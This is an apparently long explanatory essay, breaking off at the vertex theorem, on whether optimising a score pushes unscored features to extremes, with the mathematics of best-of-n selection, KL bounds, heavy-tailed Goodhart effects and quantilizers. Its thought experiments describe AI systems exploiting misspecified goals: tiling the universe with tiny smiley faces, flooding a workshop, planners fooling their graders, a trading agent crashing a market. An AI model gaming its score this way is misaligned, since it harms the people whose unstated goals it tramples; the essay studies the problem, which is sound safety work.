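# Does selecting on a score in a high-dimensional space make the winner extreme on what the score ignores?

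## What is being claimed about options picked by a score?

Selection by a score means ranking options by a single number and keeping the highest. A breeder who keeps the cows with the highest milk yield selects this way, and so does a program that drafts a hundred answers to a question and shows the user the one with the best rating. An option can be any candidate plan, design, text or outcome, and describing it fully may take a great many dimensions. A cow has a temper, a gait, a fertility rate and a coat colour as well as a milk yield. Usually only a few of these dimensions enter the score. The rest are unscored dimensions, though some may still rise or fall with the score, as fertility might with milk yield.

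Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have argued that the option with the highest score will tend to be extreme on some of the dimensions the score ignores. This matters in practice because people who write down a goal for a machine leave out most of what they want. One version of the argument rests on two geometric claims. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the probability sits in thin regions, and an objective that is a plain weighted sum of the dimensions reaches its highest value at a corner of the set of possible options. Both claims are true, but it is much less clear whether they support the conclusion.

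Stuart Russell (2014) stated the claim briefly in *Of myths and moonshine*, a November 2014 reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which people get what they ask for instead of what they want.

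For example, if a plan is described by a thousand quantities and only three count towards the goal, the claim is that the chosen plan will often have many of the other 997 at or near the ends of their ranges. Russell gave no proof in the comment and did not specify when "often" applies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more specific claim, which he calls edge instantiation. He hypothesises that for most goals people might try to formalise or teach, the maximum lies at a weird extreme they did not intend. His best-known example began as a reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful system with that goal would tile the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Many objects pass as smiles, and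 if more smiles are better, the best outcome has as many as possible, which requires making each face as small as it can be while still passing.

In Yudkowsky's account, the result depends on maximization as well as ambiguity. A random draw from everything that passes as a smile might also have surprised Hibbard, but in no particular direction, whereas the maximum is reliably among the smallest things that pass.

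The size of the faces is extreme because it trades off against their number. A kilogram of material can make one face of a kilogram or a million faces of a milligram each, so making more faces from the same material means making each one smaller. A coupling is a link like this, where raising the score changes an unscored dimension. The colour of the faces has no obvious coupling to their number, so the example gives no reason to expect an extreme colour.

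Yudkowsky's other standard case borrows from the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water, and it floods the workshop. In the simplest version, the score rises with the amount of water, so four thousand buckets score higher than four. If a rule forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it uses the 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers that flood the workshop. If the score is instead capped at 1 for four buckets or more, with 0 for anything less, a machine that maximises the probability of success will still keep going, because many helpers refilling the cauldron raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. Even if the machine accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, flooding the workshop still qualifies, and the machine can choose it if an internal step ranks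 plans by something else, such as how little disk space they use.

Yudkowsky expects each simple patch to move the maximum to another odd extreme, though he doesn't call the problem unsolvable. These examples are thought experiments, and each assumes a link between the score and something it ignores (more faces mean smaller faces, more water means a wetter floor). They leave open what happens to unscored dimensions that have no such link.

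### Three claims about one car

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, gives an example that helps distinguish the claims. An AI driving a car is told only to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out a maximum speed, a maximum acceleration, respect for traffic rules, and the survival of the passengers and everyone else. Under ordinary conditions, these omissions may have no visible effect. Armstrong argues that this is because unstated goals usually either change along with the stated one or hardly change at all. For example, if no driver in the training examples ever killed a passenger, passenger survival never varied.

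Suppose the car has picked the fastest trip it could find. The existence claim is that this trip is extreme on at least one unscored dimension. This claim is weak because anyone who records enough about a trip (cabin temperature, the number of left turns, the share of red cars among those overtaken) will probably find something very unusual, and would be just as likely to find it if the driver were in no hurry.

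The excess claim is that the chosen trip is more extreme on unscored dimensions than an unselected trip would be. Testing this means comparing fast trips with ordinary ones on the same dimensions. Very likely, the two groups will differ in hard braking but not in cabin temperature.

The limit claim is stronger still. It says that selection pushes the dimensions that matter but are not scored to the limits of their feasible range. On the trip to the airport, the engine runs at its top speed, the tyres are at the edge of their grip, and the passengers' safety is as low as it can be if the car is still to arrive.

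People switch between these claims, but evidence for one may not support another. A list of oddities about the fast trip supports the existence claim but not the excess claim, because an ordinary trip would yield a list too. A measured difference between fast and ordinary trips supports the excess claim, but the difference might be only eight kilometres an hour, which could leave the car far below its top speed. It need not even support the existence claim, since a trip can be slightly further from the average than most without being far from it. The limit claim implies the existence claim, because a car at top speed is extreme on speed. But one car at top speed is poor evidence that selection put it there if every car on that road drives at top speed.

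Russell's sentence and Yudkowsky's hypothesis are both close to the limit claim, the one that would justify alarm. The existence claim is far easier to support, so it matters which of the two an argument establishes.

### Measuring how unusual an option is

We need a scale to call something "extreme" or "atypical". Suppose the drive to the airport takes 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 5 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of trips take between 35 and 45 minutes, about 95% take between 30 and 50, and only about one in 740 takes less than 25. A 25-minute trip is three standard deviations below the average. It is extreme on the dimension of time, and it is atypical, meaning rare among trips that nobody selected.

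Correlation measures how closely two dimensions move together, from −1 (one falls in step as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they rise in step). For example, if speed and hard braking are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, then among trips with speed two standard deviations above the mean, hard braking averages one standard deviation above its mean.

The tail of a distribution is its far end, and some tails thin out much faster than others. A normal distribution has a light tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) gives the example that fewer than 1% of draws at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A distribution has a heavy tail if, for instance, the chance of exceeding any number x above 1 is 1/x². In that case, 64% of the draws that pass 4 also pass 5, and 64% of those that pass 40 also pass 50. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas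 and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the formal definition, which is that a heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential. This means that for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without bound as x grows.

Selection itself needs a measure too. Best-of-n selection is the simplest kind: draw n options independently and keep the one with the highest score. With normally distributed scores, the best of 100 lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A more general measure is the KL divergence, which gives the distance that one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between each option's new probability and its old one, and average over the new distribution:

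D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here Q is the old distribution and P the new one. If nothing has changed, the divergence is 0. If P keeps only the top 1% of options, each remaining option becomes 100 times as probable, and the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Developers of language models often penalise the divergence during training to keep the model close to where it started.

The feasible set contains all the options that the constraints allow. If someone has up to ten hours to divide between two jobs, the feasible set is a triangle, because neither job can take less than zero hours and together they can't take more than ten. A vertex is a corner of a flat-sided set like this one, a point that is not midway between two other feasible points. The triangle's vertices are no work at all, ten hours on one job, and ten hours on the other. An even split of five and five is on the edge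 but isn't a vertex, because it is midway between the two ten-hour plans.

### The objection from limited search

A strange option at the maximum of a score is not much of a threat if no machine ever reaches it. A system limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans and take the best. Alex Turner, in a discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argues that realistic minds do not maximise over every possible plan, and so never meet the worst difficulties. On his view, those difficulties come from particular designs, such as a planner that aims for a high mark from a separate component that grades its plans. Such a planner has an exponentially large space in which to find a plan that fools the grader. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also argues that optimisation is limited, because errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation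 keep trained systems from exactly meeting the objective that their developers set.

A search that falls short of the maximum might still turn up a disastrous option that happens to score well. The second half of the objection concerns how likely that is. Thomas and Kwa model the score as an option's true value plus an error that is independent of the value. Suppose an error has to reach ten standard deviations before it does real damage. If the errors are normal, the largest among a billion options will be around six standard deviations, and the chance that any of them reaches ten is less than one in a hundred trillion. With the 1/x² tail, the largest of a billion errors would be somewhere around 30,000. The risk therefore depends heavily on the tail. Thomas and Kwa's summary is that someone who faces heavy-tailed errors shouldn't optimise too hard, while someone with light-tailed errors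 can go "full speed ahead". They support this with theorems for independent errors. Kwa and colleagues also tested open reward models (programs that rate a language model's text), and the ratings look light-tailed.

This is a good objection, but it assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues themselves say doesn't seem to hold in reality. A reviewer of the earlier post gave the example of smiles. A smile on a human-looking face is ordinarily a sign of a happy human, but it stops being one in a world with far more replicas than people. The error there grows precisely where a strong search would go, rather than being random noise added to the value. Replying to comments, one of the post's authors granted that the case where pursuing one goal damages another is probably more important, and said they had not set out to model it.

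Geometry might answer the objection because neither of its two facts depends on a rare error. If options in a high-dimensional space are already unusual, even a short search returns something unusual. If the high scores lie towards the corners, a search that follows the slope of the score moves towards the limits of many dimensions at once, no matter how light the tails are.

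## How unusual is an option picked at random?

To tell whether selection made an option unusual, we need to know how unusual a random option is. The simplest model of a random option is a standard normal vector, a list of d numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number is one feature of the option, measured in standard deviations from that feature's average. With d = 1,000, the list might describe a trip to the airport by its speed, its cabin temperature and 998 other features. Real features are rarely independent or exactly normal, which changes some of the answers below.

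### The thin shell

An option's length is its distance from the point where every feature is average. By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the square root of the sum of the squared features. Each squared feature averages 1, so the sum averages d. Each square has a variance of 2, but over many features the high and low ones mostly cancel out, so the sum has a standard deviation of only √(2d). For d = 1,000, the squared length is about 1,000, give or take 45, so the length is about 31.6, give or take 0.7.

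The spread of 0.7 hardly changes with d. With ten features, the length is about 3.1, give or take 0.7, which is a fairly wide spread for that length. With a million features, the length is 1,000, still give or take 0.7, so nearly all options lie in a shell that is very thin relative to its radius. Vershynin's graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) proves a more general version of this result for independent features whose tails are about as light as a normal distribution's or lighter.

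This is the first of the two geometric facts in the AI safety argument. The "thin region" is the shell where the ordinary options are. It is thin because these options have nearly the same length, not because their individual features are similar. Vershynin shows that a standard normal vector has a standard normal value along any single direction, however many other directions there are. Cabin temperature therefore varies exactly as much in a list of 1,000 features as it would alone.

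The options in the shell are also far from each other. Two random options with 1,000 features are typically 44.7 apart, which is further than either is from the all-average point. Even the nearest of a billion others would usually be about 39 away. So a machine's plan can be unlike any plan someone has seen before and still be no more unusual than a plan drawn at random.

### Why smooth features stay near their medians

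The length is one example of a more general effect called concentration of measure. Let f be any number we can compute from an option, such as its length or the average of its features. If moving the option by a distance of 1 changes f by at most L, then f is close to its median for almost all options.

Let M be the median of f. At least half of all options have f no higher than M, and any option within a distance t of that half has f no higher than M + Lt. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest share of options that can lie that close. Among all sets that hold half the probability, the one with the fewest options nearby is one side of a flat cut through the middle, such as all trips with below-average speed. The options within a distance of 3 of that set are those with speed less than three standard deviations above average, which make up 99.87% of all options. Any other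 half has at least that share within the same distance, so f is at most M + 3L for at least 99.87% of options. The same argument bounds f from below, so f lies within 3L of its median for at least 99.7% of options.

The usual way to state the result uses the mean:

P( |f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −t² / (2L²) )

Here X is a random option, E f(X) is the mean of f over all options, t is any distance from that mean, and L is the limit on how fast f can change. This version of the inequality, with the constant ½, comes from *Concentration of Lipschitz Functions*. Vershynin leaves the constant unspecified. He also notes that the mean and the median are close enough here that either can be used, with a different constant.

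The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so how informative the bound is depends on f. For the average of all 1,000 features, L is about 0.03, and the chance that the average is more than 0.1 from zero is at most 1.3%. For the length, L is 1, and the bound is still informative because a deviation of 3 is small compared with the typical length of 31.6. L is also 1 for a single feature, such as cabin temperature, but there "within 3 of the mean" is just the spread of an ordinary bell curve, and concentration of measure doesn't narrow its range any further.

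It also needs many independent sources of variation, which a long list of features may not have. If one hidden factor set all 1,000 features to the same number, the length would be 31.6 times the size of that number, so the length could easily be 5 or 60. Vershynin points out that real data with many dimensions often lies close to a space with only a few. For example, a farmer who records 1,000 facts about each cow may be measuring the same few dozen traits repeatedly.

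### Almost every option is extreme on something

A normally distributed feature lies more than three standard deviations from its average 0.27% of the time, so an option with 1,000 such features has an average of 2.7 that are this extreme. If the features are independent, the chance that an option has none is 0.9973 to the power of 1,000, or about 7%, so about 93% of options are extreme on at least one feature. With 100 features the figure would be 24%, and with ten it would be under 3%.

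With enough independent features, the existence claim is true of nearly every option, whether or not anyone selected it. Concentration of measure helps make it true, because the size of an option's most extreme feature is a smooth function with an L of 1 and so barely varies from option to option. With 1,000 independent features, its median is about 3.4 standard deviations, and for nine options in ten it is between about 3 and 4. An option with no feature beyond two standard deviations would be far more unusual, with a probability below one in 10^20.

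Someone who names a feature before looking at the trip will almost always find an ordinary value. The cabin temperature, for example, has a 99.7% chance of being ordinary, while the chance that every feature is ordinary is 7%. Safety worries are usually about features that people can name in advance, such as whether the passengers survive. For those, the relevant baseline is the 0.27% chance that a given feature is unusual, not the 93% chance that at least one is.

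The baseline is also needed to test the claim that a selected option has an excess of extreme features. Three features beyond three standard deviations is what chance would produce. Seven or more would occur in about 2% of unselected options, and thirty would need an explanation other than chance.

Correlated features complicate that test. The average count is 2.7 whether or not the features are correlated, but when they are, the extreme values are concentrated in fewer options. If all 1,000 features were copies of one feature, 99.7% of options would have no extreme features and the rest would have 1,000.

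For features with hard limits, we can count how many fall near a limit. Suppose each of 1,000 features is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others. An option picked at random will have, on average, 20 features in the top or bottom 1% of their ranges, and the chance that it has none is about one in 600 million. So a few features near their limits are not a sign of selection.

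An option picked at random from a high-dimensional cube is almost never near a vertex, because all of its features would have to be near their limits at once. With 1,000 features and the same 1% margin, the chance of that is 0.02 to the power of 1,000. People sometimes say that the volume of a high-dimensional cube is all in its corners, but this is true only if "corners" means everything outside the largest ball that fits inside the cube. A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, illustrates this by simulation. The ball covers 78% of the cube in two dimensions, where it is a circle in a square, but only 0.2% in ten dimensions.

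### The missing average man

The same arithmetic applies to measurements of real bodies. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels used a 1950 survey of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to check whether designers could work from the dimensions of an average man. From more than 130 measurements he picked ten that matter for clothing, and counted a man as average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. This was generous by tailoring standards, since for most of the measurements the range was at least as wide as a full clothing size. For most of the ten measurements, between 24% and 31% of the men qualified as average, though 42% did for neck circumference.

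Daniels then applied the ten criteria one after another. The last column below gives the number of men who would have remained if the measurements were independent, calculated from the product of the shares who met each criterion separately.

| Criterion added | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
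| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Nobody was average on all ten. If the measurements were independent, the Air Force would have needed about 87 surveys of this size to expect one such man. But body measurements are correlated, since tall men tend to have long arms, so two men were left after nine criteria instead of the 0.05 that independence predicts. The final zero was partly luck, because two men who each had a one-in-four chance of passing the last test would both fail more often than not. The fall from 4,063 to two doesn't depend on that test.

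Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men. Of these, 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, 29 were below that band and 9 were above it. He was more average than most people, who would have about 40 in the band, but a designer who assumed an average man would still have been wrong on the other 38.

The airmen in the study were unusual in their combinations of measurements but mostly not in any single one, so the study doesn't show that everyone is extreme on something. A man half a standard deviation taller than the mean fails the first test, and nobody would call him extreme. If we set the threshold at three standard deviations instead, and treat the measurements as normal and independent, fewer than 3% of men would be extreme on any of the ten. With 131 measurements the figure would be 30%, and the correlations between them would lower it.

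### Why the most probable point is a strange one

In the normal model, the man Daniels was looking for corresponds to the origin, the point where every feature is exactly average. Probability density is highest there, and with 1,000 features it is about 10^217 times the density at a typical option. But fewer than one in a million random options fall within a distance of 28 from the origin.

The shell is near √d because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and there is almost no volume near the origin. Between half the typical length (15.8) and the typical length (31.6), the density falls by a factor of about 10^163. But doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2^1,000, or about 10^301, which far outweighs the fall in density. If the radius doubles again, the volume grows by the same factor, but the density falls by a factor of about 10^651, which outweighs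 the gain in volume. The two effects balance near √d.

The case study from Stan gives a version of this without geometry. Suppose an attempt succeeds 80% of the time and someone makes 100 attempts. The most probable single sequence is 100 successes, with a probability of about 2 in 10^10. Any particular sequence with 80 successes and 20 failures is about a trillion times less probable, but there are more than 10^20 such sequences, and together they account for about a tenth of the total probability.

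A perfect run is atypical because it has no failures, and the origin is atypical in much the same way. Plotting the 1,000 features of a typical option would give a bell curve, with about 317 features more than one standard deviation from average and about 45 more than two. At the origin, all 1,000 features have the same value. The origin is rare because its features vary too little, though none of them is extreme. An option can therefore be atypical without being extreme on anything we could name. The most probable texts under a language model have the same problem.

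## What does picking the best of many options do to features the score ignores?

Selecting on a score moves an unscored feature only if the feature is related to the score. In the last section's normal model, we can calculate exactly how far it moves. Suppose someone draws 1,000 trips to the airport at random and keeps the fastest. Speed is the score, and cabin temperature and hard braking are two of the 999 features the score ignores.

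### Splitting an option into its score and the rest

A linear score is a weighted sum of features. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, the score is a standard normal number too, and the ranking of the options stays the same. Every option then splits into two parts:

X = S · w + R

Here X is the option, w is the list of weights, S is the option's score, and R is what remains of X after removing the part along w. If the score is speed alone, S is the trip's speed and R holds the other 999 features. If the score mixes several features, R is harder to describe, but the split works the same way. A standard normal vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate X so that the score is the first coordinate and R is all the others.

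In this model S and R are independent. Picking the highest of n scores uses only S, so it doesn't change the distribution of R. If T is the winner's score, the winner is T · w + R, with R distributed as it was before selection. The fastest of 1,000 trips is as likely as any other trip to have an extreme cabin temperature.

So the excess claim is false for features that are independent of the score, however many there are. The winner still has some features that are extreme by chance, but no more of them than an unselected trip. This doesn't require normal distributions. Even if the score or the feature has a heavy tail, selecting on the score doesn't change the distribution of an independent feature.

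The winner also stays in the thin shell. With 1,000 features, the best of a million options has an average squared length of about 1,023, only half a standard deviation above the average for an ordinary option.

### How far a correlated feature moves

Hard braking is different because fast trips have more of it. If a feature has correlation r with the score, its value for the winner is r · T, where T is the winner's score, plus an independent remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The feature's value therefore shifts by r · t on average, where t is the average of T, about 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 4.9 for the best of a million.

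With a correlation of 0.5, the fastest of 1,000 trips has hard braking that is, on average, 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. This shift has a large effect on the tail, raising the chance that hard braking is more than three standard deviations above the mean from about 0.13% to about 6%. With a correlation of 0.1, the shift is only 0.3 standard deviations and the chance rises to about 0.4%.

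The correlation is enough here because speed and braking are jointly normal, but in other cases it can mislead. Suppose drivers drift farther from the middle of the lane as they go faster, half to the left and half to the right. Lane position then has no correlation with speed, but the fastest trip is still far to one side.

Picking the option with the highest score can even push a feature in the opposite direction from its correlation with the score. In *Whether or Where*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated ratings equal to an option's true quality plus a normally distributed error. In some simulations, the error varied most for the worst options, so an extremely high rating was more likely to come from a bad option with a noisy rating than from a good one with a steady rating. In four of these settings, the winner's quality eventually fell as the number of draws grew, and in the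 worst setting it fell below that of a random option. The ratings were still informative overall, and their rank accuracy reached 0.83 in one of the four settings.

### The shift budget

Suppose many unscored features are each correlated with the score but not with each other. They can't all move far. Each correlation is the length of the score's direction along one of several perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the correlations add up to at most 1. Since each feature moves by its correlation times t, the squared shifts have a budget:

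(shift of feature 1)² + (shift of feature 2)² + … ≤ t²

For the best of a million, t² is about 24, which is enough to move one feature by 4.9 standard deviations, about 24 features by 1 each, or about 2,400 features by 0.1 each. Spreading the shift over more features makes it harder to notice. Among 2,400 features, chance alone puts about 6.5 beyond three standard deviations, and a shift of 0.1 in every feature raises that to 6.8. Nobody could detect this difference by looking at one winner, even though its score is the highest of a million.

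If the features are correlated with each other, their squared correlations with the score can add up to far more than 1. This can happen when the features share a cause. For example, if a driver's recklessness affects speed, braking, lane changes and following distance, then selecting for speed also selects for recklessness, which shifts the other three. The features largely repeat the same information, so the sum counts it many times.

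Suppose 1,000 unscored features all have the same correlation ρ with each other and the same correlation r with the score. The largest possible r is √((1 + 999ρ)/1,000), which is close to √ρ unless ρ is tiny. If ρ is 0.04, which few people would notice in a scatter plot, all 1,000 features of the highest-scoring of a million options can be shifted by about 1 standard deviation. If the features were independent, only about 24 could shift that much. With the shift, about 20 features would be beyond three standard deviations, compared with 2.7 without it. If ρ is 0.25, all 1,000 can shift by 2.4 standard deviations, and about 260 would be beyond three.

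These are the largest possible shifts, and they occur only if the score is aligned with the common cause. If the score is unrelated to recklessness, none of the features shifts. So whether the excess claim is true depends on how the features are correlated with the score and each other, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine those correlations.

### How far best-of-n can move a distribution

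So far we have assumed a linear score. A real score might be a complicated program that uses every feature, so we need limits that don't depend on the score's form.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so we can replace each score with its percentile, u, which runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. If there are no ties, selection multiplies the probability of an option at percentile u by exactly n · uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 1,000, only options in the top 0.7% become more probable. The very top option becomes 1,000 times as probable, but an option that beats 99% of the others becomes about 1/23 as probable.

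The logarithm of the ratio n · uⁿ⁻¹ is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for a winner, so the KL divergence is

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 12.8 for the best of a million, slightly less than the ln n from keeping the whole top 1/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers on language models had treated as always exact, is only an upper limit when there are finitely many possible outputs. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most put all the probability on the better output, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. Mroueh (2024) extended the upper limit to outputs that vary continuously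 in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so choosing the best of a million options moves the distribution no further when each option has a billion features than when it has one.

To turn the divergence into a limit on features, we can use an inequality by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. Imagine pairing unselected options with selected ones so that the members of each pair are as close together as possible. The root-mean-square distance between the partners is called W₂. If the unselected options are standard normal vectors, then in any number of dimensions

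W₂² ≤ 2 · D

The average option moves by at most W₂, so the total shift in the features' means (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, as in the budget above) is at most √(2D). For the best of a million options, this limit is 5.06, and a linear score produces a shift of 4.86.

*Stability of Talagrand's Gaussian transport-entropy inequality via the Föllmer process* (2019) notes that the inequality becomes an equality when the whole distribution shifts without changing shape. Best-of-n falls slightly short of equality because it also narrows the spread of scores, from 1 to about 0.25 for the best of a million, which adds to the KL divergence without moving the mean.

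A simpler argument gives a slightly better limit for best-of-n. The winner's value in the direction the means have moved can't be higher than the highest of the n values in the pool, which averages t. So no score can shift the means by more than t in total when the base is standard normal. Talagrand's inequality also covers other kinds of selection, such as training a language model with a penalty on its KL divergence.

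*A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities* (Gozlan, 2008) showed that an inequality of this form holds only for base distributions that concentrate as a normal distribution does, at a rate that doesn't worsen as the number of dimensions grows. Mroueh gives a version for a single feature that needs a weaker condition. If the feature's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its mean moves by at most σ · √(2D), whatever the other features are like.

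### Rare events

A limit on averages may not reassure someone worried about a rare disaster, but the probability of a rare event is also limited, under almost no assumptions. The winner of n random trips can be a crash only if at least one of the n trips was a crash. If a random trip crashes with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np.

This holds for any score, any number of dimensions and any tails. It also holds for any rule that picks one of the n draws, even if it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring one. For example, soft best-of-n picks one of the n options at random, with higher-scoring options more likely. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse this rule in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

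The table compares the limits. Its last column is for an event that happens once in a billion unselected options.

| Draws (n) | Winner's average score (t) | KL divergence | Limit on total shift, √(2D) | Highest chance of a one-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
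| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 6.3 | 63% |

Increasing the number of draws from a million to a billion raises the largest possible shift in the means by only a quarter, but it can make the event more than 600 times as likely. So a search can shift the averages of its features only mildly while taking a particular rare outcome from negligible to likely.

For this to happen, the rare outcome has to score very well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring output has a true value of only 0.1 out of 1, and the base produces it 0.5% of the time. Its chance of being the winner is 4.9% with ten draws, almost the np limit of 5%, 39% with 100 draws, and over 99% with 1,000. As the number of draws increases, the winner's average true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as selection removes the common bad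 outputs, and then falls towards 0.1.

A developer who tests with few draws and deploys with many could miss such a problem. Gui and colleagues prove that if a defect affects only the top share δ of scores, its effect on the winner's average value with n draws is at most the full range of values times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a defect in the top 1 in 10,000, this limit is about 1% of the range with 100 draws and 63% with 10,000.

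### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a design for AI systems on a limit of the same kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it crashes the market in the process. Taylor's alternative to such a maximiser, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the trades of human professionals. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

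A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution. If human traders would crash the market once in a billion trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% would do so at most once in a million. The average of any measure of harm that is never negative also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. This holds even for side effects that nobody thought to put in the score.

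Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, but the quantilizer gets a higher average score under it. Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest average score of any selection method that keeps every action's probability within a fixed multiple of its base probability, as *when to use quantilization* explains. With normally distributed scores, picking at random from the top 0.1% gives an average of 3.37, against 3.24 for the best of 1,000. The quantilizer makes every action it might take 1,000 times as likely as its base probability, while the best of 1,000 reaches that multiple only for the very highest scores.

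A program that can draw from the base but can't list its contents has a simple way to build one. It draws options until one scores above a threshold, then returns that option. If a share q of options passes, this takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure for language models under the name "rewind-and-repeat". In their comparison, best-of-n gives a better trade-off between win rate against unselected outputs and KL divergence from the base, but rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for a given amount of computing. Best-of-n may therefore suit someone who mainly fears drifting from the base distribution, while rewind-and-repeat may suit someone with a fixed computing budget.

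### Where the limits stop helping

The np limit is useless when the harm is common. If 1% of trips do some damage, the limit for 100 draws is 100%. The true chance of damage could be as high as 63%, if the damaging trips are always the fastest, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could then do damage every time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a milder case. A small language model answered school maths problems, and a reward model picked from up to 512 of its answers to each. The share of correct picks peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512. Wrong answers were common before selection, so np was far above 1 and gave no useful limit.

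Heavy tails weaken the limits on averages. The worst case for a feature is a score that ranks options by that feature alone. The next table shows this case, with all figures in standard deviations above the mean.

| Distribution of the feature | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | 13.9 | 155 |
| Highest possible with a finite variance | 22 | 707 |

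The KL divergence is the same in every row, so it can't by itself limit how far a feature moves. For exponential and similar tails, Mroueh gives a limit with an extra term proportional to D, so it can grow as fast as ln n rather than √(ln n). The last row uses his limit based on the chi-squared divergence, a different measure of distance. This limit covers every feature with a finite variance, but at 707 standard deviations it is too large to be reassuring. A feature whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x² has no finite variance, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but the np limit does. If the feature exceeds some harmful level once in a billion options, the best of 1,000 exceeds it at most once in a million.

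Repeated selection is a bigger exception to these limits, because they are all relative to the pool the options come from. Suppose someone picks the best of 1,000 options, generates 1,000 new variations around the winner, picks the best of those, and so on for ten rounds. If each new pool varies as much as the first, the final winner's score averages 32 standard deviations above the original mean. A single pool of 10,000 options, which takes the same number of draws, would give 3.9. An unscored feature with a correlation of only 0.1 would move by 3.2 standard deviations over the ten rounds, against 0.4 in the single pool. Animal breeders select in rounds like this, although their pools don't keep all their original variation.

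Separate decisions can also add up, even if each starts from the same base. A comment in *explained simply quantilizers* warns that a quantilizer that chooses anew each trading day can do much worse than its daily limit suggests, because of correlations between days. Suppose a market crashes only after ten consecutive days of heavy selling, and a human trader sells heavily on one day in ten, independently of the other days. The human causes a crash in one ten-day period out of ten billion. If heavy selling makes up the top 10% of the human's actions by score, a quantilizer with q = 10% sells heavily every day and is certain to crash the market. Each day it stays within its limit of ten times the base probability, but over ten days those factors multiply to ten billion.

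The last gap is a very large n. For normal features this matters less than one might expect, because the winner's average score grows so slowly with n that reaching ten standard deviations would take about 10²³ draws. But if a program can calculate the best option directly instead of drawing at random, there is no n to put into the np limit. And when options vary continuously, the KL divergence of a single chosen option from the base is infinite.

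## Why do the best solutions to linear problems lie at corners?

When a program calculates the best option directly, the option it returns depends on the shape of the feasible set. If the score is linear and the feasible set has flat sides, at least one vertex has the highest score. This is the second of the two geometric facts in the AI safety argument.

Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between a job that pays $30 an hour and one that pays $20. Each hour moved from the $20 job to the $30 job gains $10, no matter how many hours have already been moved, so the best plan is to spend all ten hours on the $30 job. That plan is a corner of the triangle of feasible plans.

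Mathematicians call a problem like this a linear program. Its score is a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint limits another weighted sum of them.

### The vertex theorem

By the vertex theorem, no option in a flat-sided, bounded, non-empty feasible set scores higher than the set's best vertex. The proof starts at any highest-scoring option and moves to a vertex without lowering the score.

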